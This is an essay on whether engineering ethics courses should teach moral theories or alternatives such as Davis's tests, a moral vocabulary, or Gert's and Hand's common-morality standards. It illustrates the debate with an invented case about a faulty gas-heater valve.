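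BMJ's *Teaching, Application and Theory* (2010), a post on the *Journal of Medical Ethics* blog, agrees with Saunders about the danger but doubts the proposed solution. Saunders hoped that students would work towards a unified theory, and the blogger replies that philosophers spend whole careers on this and most make trivial advances at best. Starting from cases may also just let students vent. These are good reasons not to expect first-year engineers to unify ethics, but they don't count much against the smaller goal of getting students to see why anyone would want a theory.

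Rieder proposes a similar plan and gives more detail about what to read. He would introduce each theory through an intuition that most people share: that being a good person matters more than any single act, that it is better to make things go better, and that some acts are wrong for anyone at any time. He would also replace the classic texts with recent ones, assigning Hursthouse instead of Aristotle and Peter Singer instead of Bentham and Mill. In his experience, students who learn that Aristotle considered women malformed men, or that Kant forbade lying even to a murderer, tend to dismiss the whole theory.

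### An invented case: the faulty valve

In a hypothetical case, a company has sold 100,000 gas heaters. One of its engineers discovers that a valve can stick open, and estimates that each heater has a 1 in 50,000 chance of killing one person. A recall would fix all the valves and cost $40 million. The engineer's manager would prefer to tell no one.

A simple cost-benefit version of consequentialism compares the recall with silence:

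| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 100,000 × 1/50,000 | 2 |
| Harm that a recall prevents | 2 × $13 million | $26 million |
| Net effect of a recall | $26 million − $40 million | −$14 million |

The $13 million per life is an assumption, but such figures are less callous than they sound. If each owner would pay $260 to get rid of a 1 in 50,000 chance of death, then 50,000 owners would together pay $13 million to prevent one expected death. The manager can therefore say that the company would be spending $400 per heater on a recall worth $260 to each owner, and that the money could do more good elsewhere.

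A fuller consequentialist analysis might favor the recall. The table leaves out injuries, fires, lawsuits and the loss of trust if the story becomes public, and if these add up to more than $14 million, the recall is the better choice. The risk estimate may also be wrong. The recall breaks even when the chance of a death is 1 in 32,500, and an engineer who has seen only a handful of failed valves can't distinguish that from 1 in 50,000.

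The table also compares only two options, silence and the recall. Suppose the company could write to every owner for a total of $1 million, telling them to close the gas tap by hand after use, and that this would prevent a quarter of the expected deaths, which is half a death, or $6.5 million of harm. The letter would then be better than both silence and the recall, as long as the average owner would value avoiding the extra trouble at less than $55. A manager who uses the table to defend silence has shown only that it is better, by this calculation, than the most expensive alternative.

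A rule consequentialist would ask what would happen if everyone accepted a rule that let companies hide deadly faults whenever a repair cost more than the harm. Companies would have a strong incentive to underestimate the harm, and customers would have little reason to trust anything they bought. But an act consequentialist might have to accept the engineer's silence if the engineer's figures were reliable, no letter would help, and nobody would ever find out.

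A deontologist can accept all the arithmetic and still object. Owners know that gas heaters carry some risk and agree to it when they buy one, but they haven't agreed to this fault because nobody has told them about it. By keeping quiet, the company uses them to save money without giving them a chance to accept or refuse, which Kant's humanity formula forbids. The $260 figure makes the manager's position more awkward, because it is supposed to reflect what owners would choose for themselves, and the company is preventing them from choosing. If they were told, some might pay the $400 themselves, and a family with a baby sleeping next to the heater might stop using it that night.

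This objection is more to the secrecy than to the risk, so it does not show that the company must pay for a recall. A Kantian might be satisfied with an honest letter. Ross would add other duties, such as not injuring people and keeping the employer's confidences, so the engineer would have more to consider than under the humanity formula.

A virtue ethicist would consider the engineer's character. An honest engineer would be uncomfortable with owners believing that their heaters are safe, and a fair one would not value their lives less than those of friends and relatives. It would be cowardly to hide the test results because the manager is in a bad mood, and rash to call a newspaper before checking whether the valve sticks. A virtue ethicist would also ask how repeatedly keeping quiet changes a person. An engineer who has kept quiet about 2 expected deaths will probably find it easier to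 keep quiet about 5. But the engineer cannot work out from any of this whether $40 million is too much to spend.

### What students learn from the valve

The best argument for the exercise is that students who apply all three theories learn more about the case than students who apply only one, even if none of the theories is correct. Students who only did the cost-benefit analysis might never ask what the owners know, while those who only talked about rights might never ask how many people are likely to die or whether a letter would save any of them. Both groups could overlook the engineer's fear of the manager.

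There is no obvious reason to stop at three theories. Two philosophers and two engineering academics recommend several others in their chapter on ethical theories for a handbook of engineering ethics education. One is care ethics, which grew out of Gilligan's work and focuses on relationships between people with unequal power. It would draw attention to tenants and children, who live with a heater that somebody else bought. Another is discourse ethics, which holds that a norm is valid only if everyone affected could agree to it in a fair discussion. Students could hold that discussion in class, with some of them playing the owners. Each new theory takes time to teach, though, and at some point a simple list of questions, which is roughly what Davis proposes, would work just as well.

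The exercise is less useful for reaching a decision. The engineer in the invented case still has to tell the manager something, and the theories provide considerations on both sides but no way to weigh them, so resolving the conflict takes a further argument. Harris would say that the engineer now understands the disagreement, which is true and helps in explaining the choice to colleagues.

### Mistakes that students make

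The same four authors describe several mistakes that engineering students make with theories. One is to pick the theory that seems to fit the case. A student reads about the valve, sees that lives and money are at stake, concludes that the case is about consequences, and so applies utilitarianism. The authors blame this on scientific training. A scientist is right to revise a theory of heat flow that doesn't match the measurements. But an ethical theory describes how things ought to be, so when the world doesn't match it, people should change the world. If utilitarianism is correct at all, it is correct for every case, including those that seem to be about promises.

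This is right about the student's mistake, but the contrast with science can mislead. Philosophers do revise ethical theories that conflict with judgments they are very sure of, such as that the surgeon in Transplant should not kill the healthy man. Rieder wants engineering students to see this back-and-forth between theories and intuitions, which John Rawls called reflective equilibrium. Testing a theory against many cases is different from choosing a new theory for each one.

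Students also combine theories without noticing the contradictions between them. Suppose a student calculates that silence has the best consequences, dislikes the result, and adds the owners' rights as a limit on the calculation. A strict utilitarian can't do this, because on that theory rights matter only when respecting them has better results overall. A strict Kantian wouldn't have let the calculation decide at all. The four authors conclude that the student's position is incoherent. Someone might be able to combine the theories more carefully, but this student hasn't explained why rights limit the calculation here and not elsewhere.

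Saunders is more worried about students who combine theories on purpose. The BMJ blog quotes his fear that they will "pick and choose among moral theories" to justify whatever they already wanted to do. The manager in the valve case could argue against the recall by appealing to consequences and against the letter by appealing to the company's right to confidentiality. Each argument might get a passing grade as an application of a theory. A teacher can catch this by asking the student to apply the same theory to both decisions.

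Students also learn outdated versions of the theories, which is mostly their teachers' fault. They hear about Bentham and Mill measuring pleasure and pain, but not about later utilitarians who replaced pleasure with the satisfaction of preferences, or who ask only for consequences that are good enough. They may never hear about the dispute over which consequences count, which matters a lot in the valve case. With 2 expected deaths and heaters that fail independently, there is about a 14 percent chance that nobody dies. Silence could therefore turn out to have been right by luck if rightness depends on what actually happens, but not if it depends on what the engineer could reasonably foresee.

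Students' knowledge of deontology also often stops at Kant. The handbook suggests teaching them how Ross dealt with conflicting duties and how later philosophers widened Kant's idea of autonomy. Kant meant the ability to give oneself a moral law, while medical ethicists now use the word for people's ability to make choices about their own lives, and explain in those terms why patients must give informed consent. This wider idea best explains what is wrong with hiding faults from heater owners. Kant's test might also give different results depending on how the engineer's maxim is described, since "I will hide faults when it suits me" is a different policy from "I will hide faults when revealing them would cost more than it saves."

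Classes tend to misuse trolley cases as well. In these thought experiments, a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone diverts it towards fewer. Students argue about the right answer, and lately about what a self-driving car should do, whereas philosophers mostly use such cases to isolate one feature at a time, for example to see whether killing is worse than letting someone die. An engineering teacher could do the same with the valve case, supposing that the owners know about the fault or that the recall costs $20 million, and asking which changes affect students' verdicts.

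According to the handbook, students would reason better if they learned current versions of the theories and the debates about them. But the handbook accepts that engineers may not need to know particular theories to practice well. Time is the main difficulty. In a course on moral theory, Davis spends about 12 classroom hours on utilitarianism and a similar amount on respect for persons, and he says his students still leave with only a rough grasp of either. A teacher with two hours could perhaps cover a single dispute, such as the one about actual and foreseeable consequences, so that students see at least one theory change in response to an objection.

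## The case for teaching ethics without ethical theories

Some philosophers would leave the theories out and spend those two hours on something else. They share Cole's aim of teaching students to reason about moral questions, and they don't object to moral theory as a subject, but they think theories are a slow and unreliable way to teach moral reasoning in an applied ethics course.

### Overload or caricature

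Lawlor (2007), in *Moral theories in teaching applied ethics*, argues that when teaching time is short, most students won't take in a theory explained with all its distinctions and refinements, but a version simple enough for everyone to follow is a caricature, which is of little use to them. Caricatures also look ridiculous, and students who assume they are the best moral philosophers can offer may dismiss moral philosophy altogether.

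*The Moral Vocabulary Approach* (von Kriegstein, 2022) describes students in Toronto business ethics courses who thought it obvious that consequentialists must support sweatshops, or that employing people violates Kant's categorical imperative. The second mistake probably comes from overlooking the word "merely" in Kant's humanity formula. A teacher can correct these mistakes by explaining how philosophers have refined the theories, but then the class is discussing the theories instead of the ethics of sweatshops.

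Another of von Kriegstein's students had a strong religious commitment and so had no interest in becoming a consequentialist or a Kantian, but was quite willing to reconsider particular questions. Philosophers mostly use theories to organize moral judgments, but students who are used to consulting a religious code may expect a theory to provide judgments in the same way, and so see it as a rival code.

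A short account of a theory can be accurate, as the one-sentence definition of act consequentialism is. But a short course leaves out the replies to objections, so students hear about Transplant and never find out what consequentialists say about it. Lawlor accepts that students need to know words like "utilitarianism" because they will come across them in their reading. He would have teachers talk about utilitarian and deontological considerations, such as how many people an act would hurt or whether it would break a promise, and say as little as possible about the theories behind them. He also accepts that his case gets weaker as students get more time and experience, so that it is strongest for first-year engineers and weakest for postgraduates in philosophy.

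### Studying motion without a theory of everything

Lawlor's other argument would apply even if the course had unlimited time. A physicist who only wants to understand motion should study motion rather than look for a theory of everything, which is much harder to find and more likely to contain mistakes. Smaller questions are often easier in ethics too. Nearly everyone agrees that killing a patient for organs, as in Transplant, is wrong, but philosophers disagree deeply about why. Lawlor adds, following Hooker, that people are more confident that they have a pro tanto duty to tell the truth than that any particular theory is correct. A student who derives such a duty from a theory is therefore basing a fairly secure belief on a much less certain theory.

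This is a good argument against choosing a theory and accepting whatever it implies. It is weaker against Harris, who uses his two theories only as partial guides. The point about caricature is a more serious objection to his approach, since his students still have to understand both theories.

The comparison with physics is also imperfect, because a physicist can check a theory of motion by timing a falling weight, whereas a class that wants to check its verdict on a payment can mostly only compare it with other verdicts. Lawlor proposes making those comparisons directly. In a reply to Benatar, Lawlor cites Peter Singer's argument about people who defend the way humans treat animals by pointing to animals' limited mental capacities. Singer asks them whether they would treat humans with similar capacities in the same way. Singer is a utilitarian, but people who are not can still feel the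 force of his question.

### Arguing about one issue at a time

Lawlor calls his alternative the piecemeal approach. His model is "A Defense of Abortion", a 1971 article by the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. Thomson worried that the debate about abortion would not progress while people argued about whether a fetus is a person. She didn't think a fetus is a person from the moment of conception, but she granted that it is for the sake of argument and asked what would follow.

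Suppose the Society of Music Lovers kidnaps you and connects your kidneys to a famous violinist. Only you have the right blood type, and the violinist will die if you disconnect yourself. Thomson thinks staying would be very kind but not morally required. The violinist is a person with a right to life, so a right to life does not include a right to everything one needs to live. An opponent of abortion who relies on the fetus's right to life therefore needs a further argument.

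An engineering student could argue about the faulty gas heaters in the same way. The manager might say that the owners accepted a risk when they bought gas heaters, so the company owes them no warning. The student could grant this risk and describe a used-car dealer who knows that the brakes on one car are about to fail. The buyer knows that cars crash, but the dealer still does wrong by saying nothing. So people who accept the general risks of a product have not accepted every fault that the seller knows about. The manager could reply that failing brakes are far more dangerous than a valve with a 1 in 50,000 chance of killing someone, and the class would then have to discuss whether the size of the risk matters. Even so, the example makes the manager's original argument look much weaker without appealing to an ethical theory such as Kant's.

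This kind of argument is better at removing bad reasons than at choosing what to do. The student has not shown whether the company should recall the heaters or just send a letter. People can also respond to an argument from analogy by looking for differences between the cases. A common objection to Thomson is that the kidnapped person did nothing to make the violinist dependent, which is not true of most pregnancies. To decide whether this matters, a class needs some view about what we owe to people we have made dependent on us, and that view will have consequences for other cases. Students who argue case by case for long enough will end up with general principles, although much less ambitious ones than utilitarianism.

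### What the theories cost

Davis agrees that moral theory can help people notice issues, look for information and think of new options. But he thinks Davis and Harris should compare costs. He argues that students and working engineers need only the help they can get "at reasonable cost", so if a cheaper method works equally well, a course should use it.

In *Professional Ethics without Moral Theory*, Davis (2014) sees classroom time as the main drawback of teaching moral theory. A course using the textbook *Engineering Ethics* would have an hour or two for theories that each take him about twelve hours to teach in a course on moral theory. He makes similar estimates for rival textbooks by assuming that a 45-hour course divides its time as the book divides its pages.

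| Textbook | Pages on moral theory | Estimated classroom hours |
|---|---|---|
| Harris, Pritchard and Rabins | 10 | 2 |
| Martin and Schinzinger | 30 | 4.5 |
| Fleddermann | 14 | 5 |
| Van de Poel and Royakkers | 44 | 6.5 |

Page counts are only a rough guide to what teachers do, but at least one real course falls in this range. The engineer Michael Loui, writing for the Online Ethics Center (2025), recalls spending three 80-minute sessions, or four hours, on moral theories. Davis spends about twice as much time on utilitarianism alone as even the most generous textbook suggests for all its theories together.

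Davis also worries about who does the teaching. Many teachers of professional ethics are engineers or scientists who picked up a little theory from the textbook, so they can teach only the few rough questions it contains. Philosophers who don't specialize in ethics know more, but they often get the theories wrong, and usually nobody is there to correct them. Even when Davis teaches the theories himself, most students in his engineering ethics classes go blank.

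Davis may worry more about the students who do take an interest in theories. They tend to like a theory because it gives a clear answer where ordinary moral thinking doesn't. A specialist would suspect that someone will soon use such an answer as a counterexample to the theory. Davis dreads hearing a student begin with "I am a utilitarian and therefore I would", because a caricature of utilitarianism usually follows. He would much rather hear the student consider the consequences, the purpose of the project and what colleagues would do, and then reach a judgment based on all of them.

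Harris titled his reply to Davis "The Cost Is Minimal and Worth It". He has a point, since his textbook takes up only about two hours, and the twelve hours are relevant only if engineers need to understand utilitarianism as well as philosophy students do. Davis answers that in two hours students learn six rough ways of thinking about a problem, three from each theory, but not the theories themselves. A teacher can provide those six faster by writing them down as questions.

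### Davis's eight tests

Davis gives students a list of tests to apply to each option. The table below gives the 2014 version and shows how an engineer might apply each test to keeping quiet about the heater valve.

| Test | Question | Keeping quiet about the valve |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Does this option do less harm than any alternative? | No, if a cheap letter would save lives |
| Rights | Would it violate anyone's rights, especially a human right? | Yes, if owners have a right to know |
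| Publicity | Would I want a newspaper to report that I chose it? | No |
| Defensibility | Could I defend it to a Congressional committee, my peers or my parents? | Not easily |
| Virtue | What would I become if I chose it often? | Someone who hides dangerous faults |
| Professional | What might my profession's ethics committee say? | That engineers must protect the public |
| Colleague | What do colleagues say when I describe the problem and propose this solution? | It depends on the colleagues |
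| Organization | What does the company's ethics officer or lawyer say? | It depends on the company |

In 2009 the list had a reversibility test in place of the rights test. For this test, the engineer considered whether they would still think the option a good one if they changed places with a person it harmed. This is close to the fourth step of Hare's method. Davis has changed the list several times and does not claim that it is the best possible. A teacher who cares about relationships, for example, could add a test for whether the option damages one.

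According to Davis, students can use all the tests after less than an hour of teaching, which also covers the other six steps of a seven-step decision procedure. He thinks students learn the tests so quickly because they come from common sense. Students have been using them for years, but usually one at a time, forgetting the others once they have an answer they like.

The list works well in the heater case. An engineer using it would ask what the owners have a right to know and consider what habitual silence does to a person, even without having heard of deontology or virtue ethics. The last three tests also require the engineer to talk to other people, which none of the three theories obviously does. Davis includes them partly because he thinks professions have special standards that ordinary morality lacks.

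### When the tests disagree

Davis tells students to look for a better option when one passes some tests and fails others. He has no formula for such cases. Suppose the engineer proposes the letter, and a colleague says that it leaves elderly owners to struggle with a stiff gas tap every night. The engineer could add an offer of a free repair to anyone who asks. Davis's advice is good, and it resembles the solution to Jay's problem with the catalysts, but it won't help an engineer who has already tried every option the company can afford.

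Students who use several theories also get conflicting answers, but Davis thinks that conflicts between tests should trouble them less. Each theory is presented as the correct account of morality, so when two disagree, at least one must be wrong, and students feel that they have to choose. Tests are not presented that way, and people routinely use several imperfect ones to look for underground water or to decide whether a witness is lying. They feel fairly confident if the tests agree. If not, they can run another or, when time is short, decide knowing that it is a gamble.

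The comparison is too reassuring. People can learn how far to trust a test for underground water by drilling wells. Engineers have no similar way to check the right answer about the valve, so they have no record of how often the publicity test has been right. The eight tests are also not fully independent, so an option that passes all of them has less support than it would from eight separate tests. Davis says that the publicity, defensibility and rights tests all reflect roughly the same concern with respecting people, and claims only that the list contains at least four fundamentally different tests.

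As Davis acknowledges, Harris also uses his theories to learn about a problem and treats neither as decisive. A student who understood this would be no more troubled by a conflict between theories than by a conflict between tests. Davis's advantage is mostly psychological, but it can matter in a classroom. Students are less likely to identify with a test than with a theory, and so less likely to feel bound by its result.

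### Why a test matters

Students who learn only the list may not know why any of the tests matters. Davis says students rarely ask. When one does, he suggests telling her to take a course in moral theory next semester and, until then, to skip the test if she doesn't see the point of it, or to propose a replacement. This is an honest answer, but it would also let the manager of the heater company drop the publicity test by saying he doesn't see the point of it.

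Harris replied that theories supply what the tests lack. In Milleson's account of the reply, people who know the theories understand what underlies the tests. Milleson concludes that science students may well need moral theory for their ethics courses to fully achieve their stated objectives.

The civil engineer David Haws raised a related concern about heuristics and case studies. His *Ethics Instruction in Engineering Education* reviewed 42 conference papers from 1996 to 1999 and found six ways of teaching engineering ethics: professional codes, readings from the humanities, theoretical grounding, heuristics, case studies and service learning. Davis's tests are heuristics, meaning rough aids to making a decision. In *The importance of meta-ethics in engineering education* (2004), Haws accepts that heuristics help students deal with moral questions independently. But he thinks that when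 students apply them rigidly to simplified dilemmas, the result is too often casuistry, by which he seems to mean arguing about each case separately without any broader principle. He also worries that case studies can lead students to judge particular acts before they have developed general principles.

The lack of principles matters most in cases without precedent. For example, an engineer may have to choose a site for nuclear waste that will stay dangerous for 10,000 years. Most of the people at risk do not exist yet, and which people will exist may depend partly on the choice. The engineer can't tell from the harm test whether a death in 8,000 years counts as much as one next year, or from the rights test whether people have rights before they are born. Colleagues may have no settled opinion, and the company's lawyer will be thinking about a much shorter period. To extend the tests to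 this case, the engineer has to know why harm and rights matter.

A teacher can give students some understanding of why an ethical test works without teaching a theory. The publicity test works because people who want to keep a choice secret often expect those it affects to object. That takes a minute to explain, and it also shows when the test will fail. Suppose the best candidate for an engineering job belongs to a minority the town hates. An engineer might want to keep the hiring out of the newspaper, even though there is nothing wrong with it. Students who know only the test might reject the candidate. Knowing why the test works would let them see that the townspeople's objection is a bad one.

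Short explanations of this kind are soon inadequate for the nuclear waste problem. Moral theorists have thought hard about future people, and an engineer could learn from them, though they disagree on this subject too. The engineer would probably learn more from an afternoon reading the literature on this one problem than from the two hours on utilitarianism and Kant that a standard course provides. Harris and Haws are right that students need reasons as well as tests, but those reasons don't have to be complete theories.

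### Elementary concepts instead of doctrines

A list of tests also spares students the problem of which theory to use. A course that presents several theories has four main options:

1. The teacher chooses one theory for everybody. This is hard to justify when philosophers disagree about which theory is correct.
2. Each student chooses a theory and sticks to it. The student's verdicts will be consistent, but they may rest on little more than a first impression from a ten-page summary.
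3. Students choose a theory for each case. This allows the picking and choosing that Saunders feared.
4. Students apply all the theories to every case. When the theories agree, any one of them would have given the same verdict. When they disagree, students have to use their own judgment.

Harris would defend using all the theories to understand the disagreement, but students could learn much of that by looking directly at what the theories disagree about. In the heater case, they could ask whether the company may do something to the owners without their knowledge to produce a larger total benefit. That question covers most of the dispute between utilitarians and Kantians, and students can answer it without knowing which philosopher held which view.

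Mathieu Bouville recommended something like this in a 2008 article on engineering ethics, which von Kriegstein quotes. He wanted students to think "in terms of elementary concepts" instead of asking what Kant or the utilitarians would do. They should ask, for example, whether an act would hurt innocent people, or whether it would fall far short of maximizing welfare. These questions are easier to answer than questions about what a complex doctrine implies, so students have more attention left for looking at the case from several sides, including those that a particular theory plays down.

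Several of Davis's tests have students imagine an audience, such as a newspaper's readers or a committee, while Bouville's questions are about the features of the act that such an audience would presumably object to. Bouville's questions are more informative but take more skill to answer, because a student has to know what counts as innocent, or as hurting someone. Students would have to learn these concepts, and von Kriegstein spent several years finding out how they could.

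### A moral vocabulary

Von Kriegstein first tried dropping the textbook chapters on theory without replacing them. The class went straight to practical topics and discussed theory only when it came up in a reading. Students liked being able to join in from the first day in their own words, and in some courses the discussions stayed unusually lively all term. But students struggled with the readings. When an author made a consequentialist argument, many students adopted the author's assumption that only consequences mattered. If von Kriegstein pressed them on it, those who objected often rejected the author's view completely instead of working out which parts were sound. Students also talked past each other, so von Kriegstein had to choose between interrupting constantly and leaving the confusion unresolved.

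Von Kriegstein next tried a handout with an annotated list of moral concepts, in three versions: giving students the list at the start and referring to it when a concept came up, having the class build the list together from the readings, and giving a lecture that worked through the whole list. All three worked better than teaching theories or teaching nothing in their place, and the lecture worked best. Even so, students rarely used the concepts unless prompted, and often misunderstood them when they did. Von Kriegstein compares the students to people who try to learn a language by memorizing words.

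The final version replaces the list with an article-length introduction, which students read before the second class. It covers these concepts, among others:

- the difference between claims about how things are and claims about how they should be
- the difference between acts that are impermissible, permissible, obligatory and supererogatory (good to do, but more than duty requires)
- how consequences and motives can affect whether an act is right
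- positive rights, which are rights to receive something, and negative rights, which are rights against interference
- how one person's right gives other people duties

Students also listen to a podcast about Michael Mastromarino, a dental surgeon who lost his license and went into business selling body parts from corpses. They arrive at the lecture furious, and von Kriegstein gets them to turn their anger into precise claims. They might say that Mastromarino violated the rights of people who had never agreed to the use of their bodies, or that his business harmed patients because some of the tissue came from people who had died of cancer or HIV. Students are also upset that his employees stripped corpses much faster than was standard, but they struggle to say what is wrong with it.

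For the third class, students read several authors on one practical question, such as affirmative action. Some write almost entirely about the rights of the people affected, and others write mostly about the effects on society. Von Kriegstein reports that students can now describe this difference and argue about whether one approach is better or whether they need both. They understand the concepts better after that one reading and lecture than earlier classes did after a whole semester with the handout.

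The students' essays changed the most. In the old course, students often wrote as if they accepted a theory they didn't believe, and many seemed to have chosen the one that gave the most straightforward answer. As soon as von Kriegstein stopped teaching theories, before the vocabulary lessons existed, most students defended opinions they really held. They seemed to think harder, and their arguments were stronger and more interesting. When the vocabulary lessons began, the essays improved again, and students confidently used ideas such as supererogation and the difference between legal and moral rights.

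This is one teacher's experience. Von Kriegstein reports no control group and no scores from graders who did not know which course the students had taken. The teacher who judged the essays had also designed the new course, and had more teaching experience by the time the later students arrived. Business students may also react differently from engineers. Still, if the essays did improve before students had a new vocabulary, the vocabulary can't explain that first improvement. Von Kriegstein's explanation, that people argue better for views they hold, is plausible and does not depend on the details of the primer. A teacher who wants to keep the theories could easily test this explanation by asking students to defend their own conclusions in essays instead of writing as Kantians.

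### Theories in disguise

Davis acknowledges that his tests correspond roughly to ethical theories. He describes the harm test as act-utilitarian, except that it ignores benefits. He links the last three tests to relativist theories, which hold that right and wrong depend on what some group accepts. Students who use the list are therefore relying on parts of several theories without having been taught philosophers' objections to those parts.

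Teaching vocabulary can also favor one theory over another. Students who learn that some acts are supererogatory will probably assume that people can do their duty without doing the most good possible. Act consequentialism, in its usual form, denies this. On that view, an engineer who spends a free weekend at home acts wrongly if inspecting a village bridge without pay would do more good. Most people find that far too demanding, so the primer's vocabulary fits the more popular view. A consequentialist could also learn the word and say that no acts fit it. But a student who meets "supererogatory" only as a definition may not realize that the existence of such acts is disputed. Von Kriegstein admits that some people will disagree with the primer's definitions, and says that it keeps them as uncontroversial as possible.

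The harm test has a more practical version of this problem, which the gas heaters illustrate. On the earlier figures, an average of 2 people would die if the company kept quiet, 1.5 if it sent the letter and none if it recalled the heaters. If one student counts only deaths as harm, the recall does the least harm and silence does the most. If another student also counts money and values each death at $13 million, silence does $26 million of harm, the letter does $20.5 million plus some inconvenience for the owners, and the recall becomes the most harmful option at $40 million.

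Both students have applied the harm test correctly. They disagree about whether the company's money should be weighed against the owners' lives, and the wording of the test doesn't settle that. Davis would tell them to try the other tests or look for a better option, and they should. But they have also found a question that consequentialists and their critics have long argued about, and this would be a good time for their teacher to spend twenty minutes explaining each side.

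## The case for teaching one shared morality

The two students who disagreed about the harm test needed to know what counts as a harm. Bernard Gert, who taught philosophy at Dartmouth College, would have given them a list: death, pain, disability, loss of freedom and loss of pleasure. Loss of money isn't on it, so a $40 million recall does harm only if the expense causes somebody one of the listed harms. Gert thought nearly everyone already accepts the same detailed moral system, so teachers could offer students much more than this list. Others would teach a few well-supported standards, good habits, the code of a profession, or a single ethical theory. Gert and the others all want moral education to have definite content, so they have to explain why teaching it isn't indoctrination.

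### Gert's ten rules

In *Morality versus Slogans*, Gert (1989) compares morality with grammar. Fluent speakers follow rules they couldn't write down, and a grammarian makes those rules explicit. Gert wants to do the same for moral judgment. He reasons that nobody can fairly blame high school students for breaking rules they can't understand, so morality must be simple enough for them to know already. He calls morality a public system, meaning that everyone it applies to understands it and can follow it without being irrational. Games are public systems too, but their rules apply only to the players.

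The first five rules forbid causing the five harms: do not kill, cause pain, disable, deprive of freedom or deprive of pleasure. The other five forbid acts that tend to lead to those harms: do not deceive, keep your promises, do not cheat, obey the law, and do your duty. "Duty" here means what a person's job, family or circumstances require, so an engineer's professional obligations come under the tenth rule. All ten rules have exceptions.

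Gert also describes moral ideals, such as relieving pain and saving lives. Nobody can follow these ideals towards everyone all the time, as they can the rules, so he thinks society should enforce the rules but only encourage the ideals. An ideal can still justify breaking a rule, as when someone fails to turn up at the movies because they are saving a life.

Many people would say that helping is sometimes required. A review of Gert's book *Common Morality* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that refusing help that requires almost no sacrifice seems wrong, not just less than ideal. Ross counted helping others as a duty, and the reviewer is surprised that Gert never mentions him. An engineer who notices a loose clamp on another firm's scaffold and says nothing has broken none of Gert's first nine rules. Gert could reply that the circumstances create a duty under the tenth, but then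 that rule implicitly includes part of the duty to help.

### Breaking a rule in two steps

Gert's procedure is for people who are thinking of breaking a rule. Duchane, the structural engineer whose client's attorney wants to hide dangerous faults from the tenants, is in this position if Duchane promised to keep the findings confidential.

1. Duchane describes the violation using only its morally relevant features, which Gert identifies with a list of questions. They cover which rule the act would break, what harm would follow from breaking it, from keeping it and from any alternative, what the owners want and believe, how Duchane is related to them, and whether this is an emergency. Duchane leaves out names and personal dislikes.
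2. Duchane estimates what would happen if everyone knew that people may break the rule in cases with these features, and compares this with what would happen if everyone knew that they may not. If engineers could reveal immediate dangers, some owners would hesitate to hire them, but tenants would be much safer. Almost any impartial person would prefer this, so Duchane may warn the tenants.

The second step resembles Kant's universal-law formula, but it asks whether one would allow everyone to act this way, rather than whether one could will that everyone do so. Gert's example is the policy of never arriving first at a party. Kant's test seems to condemn this policy because there would be no parties if everyone followed it, but nobody minds if everyone is allowed to follow it.

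The procedure also explains why consent matters so much in medicine. Any rational person would let doctors cause pain to save the life of a patient who agrees to it. If the patient refuses, rational people disagree about whether to allow it.

In 1989 Gert reported that every moral disagreement he had met in seven years on a hospital ethics committee was based on a disagreement about the facts. By 2011 he was putting more weight on disagreements that remain when everyone has the same facts. People may rank harms differently, or disagree about whether morality fully protects fetuses and animals. They may predict different effects from publicly permitting an act. They may also interpret a rule differently, and disagree, for instance, about whether dyeing one's hair is deceptive.

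Differences of interpretation matter a great deal in the case of the gas heaters. The company has to justify saying nothing about the valve if its silence counts as deceiving the owners or if another rule applies, but not otherwise. Students have to settle whether the silence counts as deception before they can start the first step.

### Why Gert prefers one description

Harris gives students two theories that he considers incomplete, one about well-being and one about respect for persons. Gert thinks that anyone who sees some truth in both should look for a description that includes both. In Gert's own system, the rules mainly protect people from one another and the ideals aim to reduce suffering, whatever its cause. Students also learn how the two interact, which Harris leaves to their judgment.

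Gert has a similar complaint about Davis's tests. The reversibility test is a version of the Golden Rule, and Gert imagines applying that rule to a burglar in his living room. If he were the burglar, he wouldn't want anyone to call the police, so the rule seems to imply that he shouldn't call them. Gert, who once sold encyclopedias, adds that by the same reasoning people should buy one from every salesman who knocks. His own procedure permits calling the police, since nearly everyone wants it known that people may report burglaries.

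This is a fair criticism of the reversibility test used alone, but Davis tells students to use several tests together. Gert says his procedure is far more reliable than the tests, but gives no evidence from students who have tried both. The second step also requires students to predict how millions of people would react to a public permission, and they could easily predict whatever suits the answer they already favor. Gert and Davis agree that students don't need to study moral theory. A teacher can use Gert's description of common morality and leave out his philosophical defense of it.

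Gert answers the charge of indoctrination by saying that he tells people only what they already think. He compares himself to a midwife and warns his audience never to accept anything just because a philosopher says it. Students can check his description of morality against their own judgments, as native speakers can correct a grammarian. However, he expects it to match their judgments "assuming that you are good moral people", so a teacher could dismiss a student who disagrees as not a good moral person. Gert also admits that he has no argument for his list of harms, and says that anyone who understands the list and still disagrees might as well stop reading. A teacher in that position can at least avoid indoctrination by letting the student remain unconvinced.

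### Hand's well-supported standards

Hand's *A Theory of Moral Education* (2018) argues for some basic moral standards rather than a whole system. Hand (2019), in *Moral education and the justification of basic moral standards*, describes the problem as a conflict between three plausible claims. These are that moral education aims to get children to accept moral standards and believe them justified, that reasonable people disagree about morality, and that teaching a standard as justified when reasonable people disagree about it is indoctrination.

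Hand responds that the disagreement doesn't extend to everything. He thinks a decisive argument supports prohibitions on killing, harming, stealing, extorting, lying and cheating, and requirements to treat people fairly, keep promises and help those in need. Gert, however, considers helping only an ideal, which makes it awkward for a teacher to present either list as what everyone already accepts.

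The argument is that people need shared rules because they are roughly equal, have limited sympathy and compete for scarce goods. Equality here means only that even the weakest can hurt the strongest by trickery or with the help of allies. In these conditions neither self-interest nor sympathy reliably prevents conflict, so people have good reason to hold themselves and everyone else to standards that keep the peace, and to support some penalty for breaking them. Such standards work only if nearly everyone takes part, because someone who gives up stealing in a community of thieves becomes an easier target.

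An engineer might accept all this and still fake inspection reports, relying on everyone else to be honest. Hand has three replies. The engineer's reasoning works only as long as most people don't follow it. Pretending to be honest every day, even with one's own family, is hard work. And most people care at least a little about those they would hurt. The first reply won't worry an engineer who is sure that most people will go on being honest, so the other two matter more. Hand also says the argument is meant for moments of calm reflection. In the moment of temptation, a habit of honesty and the prospect of shame should stop the engineer.

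On this theory, Reid can teach directively that bribery is wrong, because it is a kind of cheating. Hand would have teachers leave open whether it is wrong to smack children or to pay for private schooling, and Reid would probably have to leave open whether engineers should design weapons.

The main published objection is in Clayton and Stevens's *The Poverty of Contractarian Moral Education*. Hand's argument is contractarian, meaning it treats moral standards rather like a contract that benefits everyone who keeps it. Clayton and Stevens object that such a contract gives strong people no reason to protect those who can neither help nor hurt them. Hand had replied that anyone may become infirm, and that people have some sympathy for the infirm. But people who will live centuries from now can't help or hurt anyone alive today, and sympathy for them is weak. Clayton and Stevens argue that Hand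 therefore can't justify teaching, as schools routinely do, that we have a duty to leave them enough resources.

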